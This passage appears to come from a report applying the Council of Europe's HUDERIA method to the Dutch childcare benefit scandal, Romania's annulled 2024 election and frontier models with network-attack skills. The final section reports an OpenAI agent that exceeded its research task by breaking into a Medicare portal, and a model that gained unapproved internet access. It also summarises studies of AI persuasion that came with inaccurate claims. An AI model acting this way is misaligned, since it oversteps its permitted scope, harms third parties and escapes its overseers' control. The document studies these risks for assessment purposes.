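If a team at the tax authority had been able to use HUDERIA in 2013, before the model went into service, the ordinary areas of concern would have served it well.

A team using HUDERIA would have noticed under equality that the model used nationality, since the protected characteristics that the Council of Europe lists include national origin and immigration status. The team would have asked under privacy whether the tax authority was entitled to use this information. The area on social security describes the situation almost exactly. It mentions AI that detects wrongly paid benefits which an authority then reclaims, and warns that mistakes can be severe and often hit vulnerable people. The area on children would have led the team to consider how a sudden debt affects a child's home. The questions about explanation and human oversight in COBRA Resources B and C would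 have shown that caseworkers did not know why they were checking a file.

The team could have acted on all this by removing the nationality indicator, showing caseworkers the reasons for each score and testing the model for bias. These changes would have been improvements, but they would not have prevented most of the harm. A parent whom the model had flagged for a fair reason would still have had to repay everything over a few lost receipts. HUDERIA's "zero questions" would not necessarily have stopped the project either, because a tool that catches mistakes before they turn into debts sounds like a good idea.

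To go further, the team would have had to ask what happens to people after the model flags them, and whether anybody corrects the authority when it is wrong. List F, the list of sectors, would not have prompted these questions, because its entry on public benefits names seven areas but omits both the rule of law and area 3, the administration of justice. List A is more useful here. Three of its questions point to area 17, and one of them gives a classifier that decides who is eligible for social benefits as an example of a system with national reach.

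### What area 17 contains

The Council of Europe describes the rule of law as a principle of governance under which everyone, including the state, is accountable to the law. The laws must be public, consistent with international human rights, equally enforced and "independently adjudicated". The description also covers the institutions responsible for ensuring that laws, rather than arbitrary decisions, govern society: the judiciary, the legislature, the executive, the legal profession, and semi-independent bodies such as ombudsmen, data protection authorities and anti-corruption agencies.

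AI can endanger this through a lack of transparency or human oversight, unintended consequences, harmful bias or weak cybersecurity, among other things. The area lists three contexts in which it may do so:

- the integrity of democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers and judicial independence;
- access to justice;
- accountability mechanisms, meaning oversight of the executive, together with anti-corruption bodies and policies.

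The area then cites twelve provisions from four human rights instruments.

| Instrument | Provisions cited in area 17 |
|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Articles 2.3 (effective remedy), 4 (limits on suspending rights in an emergency) and 14 (fair trial) |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Articles 6 (fair trial) and 13 (effective remedy) |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Articles 41 (good administration), 42 (access to documents), 47 (effective remedy and fair trial) and 48 (presumption of innocence and right of defence) |
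| American Convention on Human Rights | Articles 8 (fair trial), 10 (compensation) and 25 (judicial protection) |

The Dutch case fits all three contexts to some degree. It fits access to justice most clearly, because parents could appeal but the highest court would not consider whether their debts were proportionate. Oversight of the executive also failed, since parliament, the ombudsman and the data protection authority had incomplete information or little influence. The separation of powers was affected less directly, because nobody attacked the judges' independence and they deferred to the tax authority of their own accord.

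### Does it only repeat individual rights?

A sceptic could say that area 17 is superfluous. Eleven of its twelve provisions also appear under area 3, and the twelfth, on emergencies, is irrelevant to childcare benefit. Area 3 covers public administration as well as courts, and its examples of risk already include the erosion of judicial independence. An assessor who asked carefully whether parents had a fair hearing and an effective remedy would have found the main problem without area 17. On this view, the parents lost because the court misapplied their rights. The Venice Commission gives this view some support by noting that the European Court of Human Rights has extended the protection of property to welfare benefits.

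Some overlap between human rights, democracy and the rule of law was probably inevitable. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a guide to the Council's early work on AI, treats the three as interdependent.

The best reply starts from the ruling that the two Convention articles did not apply. A team in the tax authority would normally follow the highest court's view of the law, so it would have recorded no interference with the right to a fair trial or to property and moved on. But a court ruling that the main safeguards do not apply to hundreds of thousands of households is itself a warning sign. An assessor has a reason to record that sign under area 17, whose description covers how institutions perform as well as what individuals can claim.

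Parliament's failure is even harder to describe as a violation of anyone's rights. No parent has a right to a parliament that acts on the ombudsman's reports, or to officials who pass on a legal memo. Yet either action could have ended the scandal two years earlier. These failures fall under oversight of the executive, which has no equivalent in area 3.

Area 17 also affects the other ratings. If nobody corrects the tax authority, each kind of mistake lasts longer, reaches more families and becomes harder to undo. A poor finding on the rule of law should therefore worsen the ratings for scope and reversibility under equality, social security and children. HUDERIA allows the mitigation plan to account for such links between harms.

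The area adds something, though less than its separate number suggests. For access to justice, a thorough reading of area 3 is nearly enough. What the area adds is checks on the executive, but the list of provisions is little help with these because almost all of the provisions are rights of individuals. An assessor who skipped the description and read only the list would probably agree with the sceptic.

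### Making the area measurable

Area 17 has no thresholds or indicators, so two teams could easily disagree about whether a system threatens the rule of law. The Venice Commission's Rule of Law Checklist, a set of benchmarks for judging a country's legal system, could fill part of this gap. The Venice Commission considered four of the checklist's principles particularly relevant to the Dutch case. The questions below are one possible way to apply them to a single benefit.

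| Benchmark | Question for the assessor | Childcare benefit in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Legality, including effective judicial review | Does the highest court check whether a repayment is proportionate? | No, under its case law since 2012 |
| Legal certainty | How long after payment can the authority reclaim the money, and why? | Up to five years, even for a minor discrepancy |
| Safeguards against arbitrariness and abuse of power | Can an official reduce a demand that would ruin a family? | No; the hardship clause covered only the test of a family's assets |
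| Non-discrimination | Does the authority treat groups differently without a good reason? | Yes, if the model already used nationality, as the tax authority says |

None of these answers requires a forecast, and most were available from the law and published judgments. The team could add figures, such as how long the authority takes to decide on objections, or how often the highest court overturns rulings in favour of parents. Later reviews could also use these figures for comparison.

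The Checklist also states that power which produces "substantively unfair, unreasonable, irrational or oppressive decisions" violates the rule of law, even if officials followed the rules. This matters here because the tax authority could cite a statute and a line of judgments in its favour.

The benchmarks describe the legal system around the model, so the team still has to work out what the model changes, for example by sending more people into a process that lacks checks. The team also has to apply the benchmarks to the specific benefit rather than to the country as a whole. The Venice Commission considers the Netherlands a well-functioning state with strong safeguards, so a team that relied on the country's general reputation would have rated it highly.

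The Commission also concluded that the Dutch safeguards eventually worked, though far too slowly. Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021) called the opinion evasive. In a HUDERIA assessment, the result depends on whose recovery the team rates. The court corrected its case law in a single day, while many families needed years to recover and some may never do so. The institutions that made the correction also still existed, which an assessor could not assume in an AI-assisted seizure of power.

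### Could an insider have foreseen it?

An assessor in 2013 could have known that the courts deferred to the tax authority, because the strict case law had begun the year before and any lawyer on the team could have looked it up. The State Advocate's advice showed that a milder reading was possible, and the Council of State's warning about hardship was on record.

It was harder to see the court's support as a danger, because to the tax authority it would have looked like proof that the policy was lawful. HUDERIA could even have encouraged that conclusion, because the team has to take account of existing legal obligations when it plans mitigation, and the highest court had just confirmed that the law required full repayment. The rulings should have raised the team's estimate of the risk, but they would probably have lowered it.

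HUDERIA has some protection against this. The positionality reflection could have exposed the team's bias towards its employer, and consultation with parents' lawyers or the ombudsman would have brought in people with a very different view of the rulings. But consultation is optional, and in 2013 the tax authority was under heavy political pressure to be tough on fraud. The fate of the 2017 memo suggests that a critical assessment might well have been filed away and ignored.

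A team could have known that such failures happen, though not that the case law would last until 2019 or that parliament would do so little with the information it had. The Venice Commission cites Ireland, where the authorities unlawfully charged elderly people for residential care for almost thirty years despite repeated doubts about the legal basis. It also cites Norway, where the welfare agency misapplied European rules on benefits for years. The Norwegian courts, including the Supreme Court, largely relied on the agency's interpretation, and some people went to prison. The Norwegian scandal emerged only in 2019, too late to help an assessor in 2013, but a team today can learn from the Dutch, Irish and Norwegian cases.

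A sensible precaution would be to rate the harm assuming that no court or parliament will step in, and to lower the rating only if there is evidence that they do. For childcare benefit in 2013, that would have meant assuming that any family the model flagged might have to repay everything. The tax authority could then have kept the model and still avoided most of the damage by reclaiming only the money that parents could not account for.

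## Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election: what the democracy dimension adds

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Twelve days later the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. Intelligence documents had alleged that a covert TikTok campaign had promoted him, and the court mentioned artificial intelligence in its reasons.

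If something went wrong in Romania's election, it was in how voters made up their minds, which falls under area of concern 16, democracy. A recount found no serious fault in the count, and nobody lost money, whereas an assessor in the Dutch case could have pointed to families with ruinous debts.

### The election and the annulment

Georgescu won 22.9% of the vote and declared no campaign spending. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, came second with 19.18%. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, finished 2,740 votes behind her and missed the second round. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

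Two days later the president released the intelligence documents. They alleged that Moscow had organised a sprawling social media campaign for Georgescu, according to ABC News' *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards*. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round, the court annulled the whole election. Its Decision No. 32 cited the opaque and unlawful use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign, along with undeclared funding.

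The Venice Commission, which had also reviewed the Dutch scandal, then considered when a constitutional court may annul an election. It addressed the question in general terms and did not examine the facts of the Romanian case, as the Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025) makes clear. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) treats annulment as a last resort, acceptable only if irregularities may have affected the outcome. A court should set out the violations and the evidence, and not rely on classified intelligence alone, because the public cannot check it. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* concluded that the ruling breached most of these principles, but that is the outlet's own reading.

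The electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. George Simion, who leads the nationalist party AUR, won the first round on 4 May 2025 with about 41%. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the second round on 18 May with 53.6%.

Romanians still disagree about the annulment. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called it a black mark on the court's history in an interview with Novacovici and Hera (2026), *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*. Dan had promised a full report, but in late November 2026 he suggested that there might be no separate report on the annulment, according to Elbers (2026), *2024*. Days later he said a report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). No report had appeared by the second anniversary, according to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024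 și niciun raport* (2026).

### What AI is known to have done

The strongest evidence is about money and advertising. Elbers reports that the presidency now gives three grounds for the annulment: opaque promotion on social media, political advertising without the required labels, and breaches of campaign finance law. None of the three requires any AI beyond what the platform itself uses.

Russia's role is less certain. According to ACTMedia's *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference* (2026), Dan has said that the annulment was not directly based on Russian interference, though this does not mean that Russia made no attempt. Gabriel Elefteriu, an analyst at the Council on Geostrategy, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained "no concrete evidence" of Russian interference. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that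 the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

The evidence about coordinated accounts is also disputed. The intelligence documents describe a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had done little until 11 November. However, a February 2026 report by the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee quotes TikTok telling the European Commission that it had found no evidence of such a network tied to Georgescu's campaign. TikTok has an interest in saying so, and the committee is a harsh critic of the EU's platform rules. Neither side has published the account data that would settle the matter.

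TikTok's recommender, a machine-learning system, was certainly involved, because it chooses most of the videos people watch on the platform. It is unknown whether it favoured Georgescu, or by how much. In December 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They cover political advertising and the risk that coordinated or automated accounts exploit the recommender, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024). More than a year later the Commission was still collecting facts, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

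There is some independent evidence on TikTok's recommender, but it comes from the rerun. Global Witness, a campaign group, found that TikTok disproportionately showed far-right content to users who had started with balanced political interests. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament, Barna and Vasile-Voiculescu (2025), cited this finding in their question to the Commission, *Inquiry on DSA enforcement*. That result could come from a biased recommender, organised manipulation of it, or one side making videos that people watch to the end.

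The court referred to "artificial intelligence" without naming a generative model or citing a text or video that one had produced. Somebody may well have used a language model to write comments, since doing so is cheap and easy, but this is a supposition. The recommender did play a part in the election, though how large a part is unknown.

### What area 16 covers

The Council of Europe's description of democracy starts with individuals' ability to take part in public affairs, vote in free and fair elections, run for office and have access to government services, all of which human rights protect. It then covers political pluralism, which depends on independent and varied media, parties with different views, fair access to public debate, and accurate and trustworthy information. The Council describes pluralism, too, as "ensured in large part by the protection of human rights".

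AI systems that influence or inform democratic processes can do harm by three listed routes, and the list is open-ended:

- deception, misinformation or disinformation caused by the system's deployment;
- manipulation enabled by its deployment;
- intimidation or behavioural control enabled by its deployment.

Each can occur at the local, national or global level. The difference between "caused" and "enabled" could matter to a developer, because a system can enable manipulation that someone else carries out. The area also covers algorithms that screen political candidates or suppress speech about public policy.

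It cites these rights:

| Instrument | Provisions cited in area 16 |
|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Articles 19 (expression), 20 (ban on war propaganda and incitement to hatred), 21 (assembly) and 25 (voting and public affairs) |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Articles 10 (expression) and 11 (assembly and association), and Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 (free elections) |
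| European Social Charter | Articles 5 (right to organise) and 6.1–2 (collective bargaining) |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Articles 11 (expression and information), 12 (assembly and association), 39 and 40 (European and municipal elections) and 42 (access to documents) |
| American Convention on Human Rights | Articles 13 (expression), 14 (right of reply), 15 (assembly), 16 (association) and 23 (participation in government) |

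Of the election rights on the list, only Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights plainly applies to Romania's presidential election. The European Convention's right to free elections concerns "the choice of the legislature", so it does not normally cover a vote for president. The EU Charter's two voting rights cover European and municipal elections.

A voter would also struggle to show a violation, because everyone could vote for whom they liked and seeing a misleading video doesn't take that freedom away. The stronger complaint is that one candidate had hidden money and help, which was unfair to the others and deprived the public of information it was entitled to. The concepts of pluralism, fair access to debate and trustworthy information describe that complaint well. An assessor who worked only from the list of rights would probably record a modest interference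 with freedom of information, under area 7, and miss the damage to the election.

The third route, intimidation, matters little here. Prosecutors have charged Simion with inciting violence in connection with election officials who rejected Georgescu's candidacy, but the case does not involve AI. Simion calls the charge political retaliation.

### Two assessors before the vote

Suppose two companies had used HUDERIA early in 2024. One runs a recommender on a video platform with millions of Romanian users. The other develops a general-purpose language model that, in this invented example, a covert campaign later uses to write thousands of comments.

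The recommender's operator would find area 16 easily. List A's example of a system with global reach is a recommender that personalises news on an international social media platform, and the entry refers the team to democracy and the rule of law. In list F, the media entry, which covers platforms, disinformation and freedom of expression during elections, also leads to area 16, but only if the team chooses it rather than "communication services", which omits democracy.

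One question in list C covers "individual-targeted curation, profiling, prediction or behavioural steering", which seems to describe a recommender system, but the explanation beneath it is about whether each person understands how the system uses their data. A platform could explain its rankings fully to every user and still show most of them the same candidate.

The language model's developer would have less guidance, because list F does not point information technology companies to area 16. It would have to identify that area from the size of its user base or from two questions about misuse. The question in list B covers whether people could repurpose the system, including dual use. The one in list C covers malicious use and gives the spread of disinformation at scale as a way to harm democracy. A careful team would find both questions and might then give the risk the following ratings,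 which are also invented.

| | Recommender's operator | Language model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | A hidden campaign exploits the rankings to promote a candidate | A hidden campaign uses the model to write comments |
| Scale | Serious | Slight: people could write the same comments |
| Scope | Millions of voters for several weeks | Unknown: the developer cannot see where the text appears |
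| Reversibility | Poor after the vote | Poor after the vote |
| Probability | Moderate | High that somebody tries, low that it affects the result |

The developer could reasonably call the impact insignificant and stop at triage. The operator would continue the assessment, but could argue that it only ranks what others post and that removing fake accounts is its security team's job.

Reversibility is hard to assess for both. Romanians voted again within six months, but more than two million people had voted for a candidate who was no longer on the ballot, and the dispute over the first vote has continued for two years. A team that asked only whether the state could hold another election would overestimate how easily the harm can be undone.

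### Questions about cumulative effects

The alleged campaign depended on several systems and groups of people working together. Somebody paid influencers, somebody controlled the accounts, and the recommender showed the videos to people who followed neither the influencers nor the accounts. A language model would have made text easier to produce. HUDERIA covers such combinations under scope, where the team considers cumulative effects on people affected now and in the future.

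HUDERIA offers three "big picture" questions. The first concerns wider harm from several systems "that serve similar functions or purposes". This would cover ten recommenders that all promote outrage, but not a recommender and a language model, because one distributes content and the other writes it. The second concerns harms with deep historical roots, such as entrenched discrimination. The third covers wider harm in combination with systems that may have similar impacts, whatever their function, so it fits the Romanian chain. However, its examples are the environment and public health, so a team could easily miss that it applies to a case like Romania's.

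The questions cover any system that could "contribute", with no minimum, so even the language model's developer should answer yes. The team will then have difficulty turning that answer into a rating.

Suppose a covert campaign uses a language model to write comments and gains its candidate 4 percentage points. Without the recommender, it would have gained only 1, because few people follow its accounts. Without the language model, its staff would have written the comments by hand, and it would have gained 3.5. The recommender's operator can therefore attribute 3 points to its system, and the model's developer can attribute half a point to its model. If five other models could have written the comments equally well, removing any one of the six would change nothing. Each developer could then accurately report an effect of zero, even though the six models together account for half a point.

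This comparison with what would have happened anyway is reasonable for many decisions, and HUDERIA's zero questions encourage it because they are about the extra risk that AI brings. The comparison goes wrong when every company in a group makes it separately, because each treats what the others do as fixed.

Better information would help, but no single company has it:

- The platform knows when accounts were created, which of them act together, and how many views come from recommendations. It could also estimate the recommender's effect by showing some users a differently ranked feed.
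- The model's developer knows which customers produce political text in bulk, but not where they post it.
- Electoral authorities know what candidates have declared, and banks and tax officials may know what they have not.
- Pollsters can ask the same voters before and after a campaign what they saw and whether they changed their minds.

The Commission's investigation of TikTok suggests how much work this takes. Before opening it, the Commission drew on declassified intelligence, third-party reports, TikTok's internal documents, its answers to formal requests, and the risk assessments it submitted in 2023 and 2024, according to EUbusiness. Few HUDERIA teams could obtain half of this evidence. TikTok was already legally required to assess risks to elections, and the Commission suspects that it did so inadequately. A voluntary assessment by the same company would probably have had the same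 weaknesses.

One way to avoid the problem is to rate the harm of the whole chain first and record each system's contribution separately. In the Romanian example, both companies would give the distortion of a national election the same high severity. The developer could still do less than the operator, but it could no longer stop at triage on the grounds that its own share looked small. Its mitigation might be modest, such as looking for customers who generate political comments in bulk and warning platforms about them. HUDERIA permits this approach but doesn't recommend it, and a company has little reason to choose the higher rating voluntarily.

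### How persuasive AI is

Even if a team could see the whole campaign, it would need to know whether AI-written political messages change minds. Experiments now answer this fairly well for people who read such messages or talk to an AI.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had not discussed the issue. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

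Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made less than one point of difference. Combining the most persuasive settings moved opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The methods that made the models more persuasive generally made them less truthful, so deception and manipulation, which area 16 lists separately, may often occur together.

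Opinions about candidates are harder to move, at least in the United States. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Poland is the closest comparison with Romania because it is also a former communist country and was electing a president.

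The evidence on plain text, which is closer to what a comment-writing campaign would use, is older. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues (2024) showed Americans either articles from real covert propaganda campaigns or versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. Models are far more capable now, so they can presumably match human propagandists easily.

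Participants in all of these experiments were paid to pay attention. Real voters scroll past most political content, and reaching them costs money. Chen, Kalla, Le and colleagues (2025) included that cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional campaigning, but found that traditional methods were still much easier to scale. A recommender changes this calculation because it can supply an audience almost free of charge. The most worrying combination may therefore be the one alleged in Romania: cheap content and free distribution, though nobody has measured its effect on an actual vote.

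### What this means for the probability rating

The rating depends heavily on how a team words the impact. AI-written messages will almost certainly persuade some voters somewhere. They are much less likely to decide a particular national election, because many people would have to see them and change their minds in the same direction, and the result would have to be close.

Romania's figures show how much the last condition matters. About 9.2 million people cast valid votes in the first round. If 1% of them had talked to a persuasive chatbot, and one in twenty of those had switched to the same candidate, that candidate would have gained about 4,600 votes. With those votes, Ciolacu would have reached the second round instead of Lasconi, who beat him by 2,740. A shift of that size would hardly have affected Georgescu, who finished some 350,000 votes ahead of third place. No assessor in early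 2024 could have known that the margin for second place would be so small.

A single probability for "harm to democracy" would hide these differences, so the team could instead rate three impacts separately: some voters are deceived, a candidate gains a substantial hidden advantage, and the outcome changes or the public stops trusting it. The experiments support a high probability for the first. To rate the second, the team needs evidence about reach, which the platform has but the model's developer doesn't. The third depends partly on how close the vote is and how the authorities react, since in Romania a court annulled the election before anyone had shown that the campaign had changed the result. The team would have to rate this third impact "unknown", because a lack of evidence doesn't justify a rating of "low".

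## Frontier models that can break into networks: whether the hazard gets identified

By late 2026, at least two general-purpose AI models could break into a well-protected simulated network without human help. Criminals could use such a model against hospitals, banks or election offices. A model working as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by itself, might also break into a network that nobody had told it to attack.

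HUDERIA can help with these dangers only if the assessor notices them, because a team rates only the harms it has listed. In the Romanian example, the recommender's operator could identify its main hazard from the product's purpose. That is much harder with a general-purpose model, because most customers buy it for reasons unrelated to attacking networks.

### What the models can do

The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the institute's hardest test of this kind so far. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build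 and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

Three models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attempted the test.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

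GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 75% success rate would have had about a 3% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection but no people watching for intruders, its software lacked the latest updates, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, the models worked without human guidance, and AISI thinks that such guidance or a bigger budget could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is what an assessor of criminal misuse would most want to know.

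Progress was also fast. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the much harder network in November. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for a lot longer.

Astra had performed so strongly in OpenAI's own preliminary tests that summer that the company could not rule out a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. The company delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). AISI later concluded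 that its own results supported a "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

AISI sees attack skills increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer can therefore create this hazard without intending to.

### Break-ins that nobody requested

On 19 June 2026, an agent inside OpenAI that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another health body, then got into the Medicare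 portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or patient-level records, or deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The government then made the breach public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

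The same month, an unreleased research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and then to release.

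The Medicare case involved no criminal and no malicious instruction. An assessor therefore has to look for hazards both from people who misuse a model and from a model that goes beyond its instructions.

### Scoping a model without a single purpose

The employment agency could have noted the purpose, context and domain of its hiring tool in an afternoon, using internal documents such as the business case.

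OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra for computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. An accurate entry under "purpose" would be something like "most work that people do on a computer", and the entry under "domain" would cover nearly every sector. List F has 35 entries and list E has 17 areas of concern, so a team that tried to be complete would have 595 combinations to consider before dividing any of them by affected group. Considering only a few typical uses, such as drafting text and fixing code, would be faster but would probably leave out the rare uses that matter most here.

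Internal documents are not much help in identifying the hazard either, because they record what the developer wants from a model. If a company set out to build a better programming assistant, its business case might not mention attacks on networks, even if the model turned out to be good at them. OpenAI, however, advertises Astra's cybersecurity skills, so its own team would have a strong indication of the hazard.

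Scoping a single task doesn't solve the problem. Notes for the June task would probably have listed its purpose as research into medical spending, its domain as health statistics, its data as published figures and the affected persons as the readers of the results. These entries would have been accurate and looked harmless. The danger came from the agent's capabilities, which have no entry in preliminary scoping.

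Other parts of COBRA also depend on the system's purpose. The question on high-impact sectors (A.1.1) begins "In light of its intended purpose", and the one on technological maturity (B.2.1) involves comparing the system with others that have a similar purpose in the same sector. The "zero questions" are written for one system that addresses one problem. List B covers critical infrastructure only where an AI system replaces it (B.3.2), so that question does not fit a system that could attack a power grid from outside.

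### The questions that could catch it

Lists A, B and C nevertheless contain several questions that could lead a team to the hazard.

Questions A.3.1 to A.3.3 cover the system's reach. For a model like Astra, the team would answer that the effects are global, that the number of people is very large and that the effects could be long-term. These answers usefully lead the team to consider democracy and the rule of law. But a popular translation app would get much the same answers, so they show that a system is important but not that it can break into networks. The questions are also worded for a system that is "fully deployed as designed" and "scales optimally", and a cyberattack would not normally be part of the design. The Medicare agent was internal, so a team that counted outside users would have found none.

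Question B.4.1 covers the motives and opportunities that a system gives "malicious actors to breach, corrupt or misuse it". The word "misuse" plainly includes a criminal who uses the model against somebody else. However, the question appears under the heading of cybersecurity, and its four examples (adversarial attacks, data poisoning, model inversion and data breaches) are all attacks on the AI system itself. A team might well pass the question to the security department and get back a good plan for protecting the model. This plan would be useful, since a thief who stole the model could run it without safeguards, but it would not cover paying customers who intend to misuse the model.

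B.6.7, on dual use, is the best match for criminal misuse. It concerns the potential for repurposing and mentions "scope creep, dual-use, capability escalation". Security work is clearly dual use, because defenders looking for flaws need many of the same skills as attackers. The Council does not define "capability escalation", but the term could reasonably cover a model that becomes more capable when given better tools or more computing power. AISI has found that models perform better in its tests when they can use more computing power, so a team should not treat one test result as the limit of what a model can do. The weakness of B.6.7 is that it assumes a system has an original purpose, and its only example is a facial recognition system put to a new use.

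**Limits on autonomous action (B.6.6).** The safeguards in this question include built-in constraints "preventing the system from autonomously exceeding its intended scope". Effective constraints of this kind would have prevented the Medicare breach. But the question applies only if the system takes or substantially informs decisions that may affect human rights in ways that call for human oversight. An agent that gathers spending figures doesn't seem to do that, so a team could skip the question in good faith.

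**Autonomy (C.5.1).** The team would certainly record that an agent like the one in June has a high level of autonomy. It would also consider whether the agent interacts with affected persons in ways that humans do not fully control. The agent interacted with a server rather than a person, so the team might find nothing to record here. The warning about "illusory" human oversight is more useful, because OpenAI could inspect what its agents had done but, with billions of runs to review, took almost two months to document the breach.

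Question C.6.1, on malfunction and misuse, is the broadest, covering breakdown, use beyond the intended scope and deliberate misapplication. Criminal hacking clearly belongs here. The Medicare breach fits less well, because the agent was pursuing an innocent task in a way that nobody had approved, without any breakdown or misuse. A team could call that a malfunction only if it had already thought of the possibility. The last part of C.6.1 concerns the extent to which the team has identified these risks, so it does little to help a team notice one it has missed.

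An assessor who already worries about hacking would have several good places to record it, and would find B.6.7 and C.6.1 hard to answer without mentioning it. But the questions can all be answered accurately by someone who has never thought about hacking and still misses the hazard. The second hazard, an agent that breaks in without being instructed to, is easier to miss because the questions mostly concern malicious users, faulty systems or decisions about people.

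A team could also find the hazard and then put it aside. In its guidance on existing law (A.2.1), the Council of Europe explains that obligations in other fields, including cybersecurity, remain under their own regulatory frameworks. That is sensible as a statement about which law applies, but a busy team could easily read it as permission to leave the risk of hacking to somebody else.

### Looking up the wrong sector

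List F causes a different problem. A developer would naturally look up its own sector, information technology and networks, and that entry lists privacy, equality, expression, property, education, culture and children. It omits physical integrity and health, as well as democracy and the rule of law, so nothing in it would make the team think of a hospital that has to cancel operations because its computers are down.

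The entry for private energy management lists even less, only equality and non-discrimination, perhaps because the drafters were thinking of unfair prices or access. The entry for public infrastructure, which also includes energy management, lists eight areas, among them physical integrity, health and the environment. A power cut is equally dangerous to a patient on a ventilator whether the state or a company owns the grid.

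Better entries would only partly fix this, because list F is organised by the sector that uses an AI system, but the harm from a break-in depends on who the victim is. The list could be more useful to a team that looks up possible targets instead of its own business.

| Target | A possible harm | Areas of concern | In list F's entry for the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hospital | Cancelled operations | Physical integrity; health | Yes |
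| Private electricity company | Power cuts that endanger patients at home | Physical integrity; health | No |
| Bank | Customers lose access to their money | Property | Yes |
| Court | Lost or altered case files | Administration of justice; rule of law | Yes |
| Electoral authority | Voters missing from the register | Democracy | Yes |

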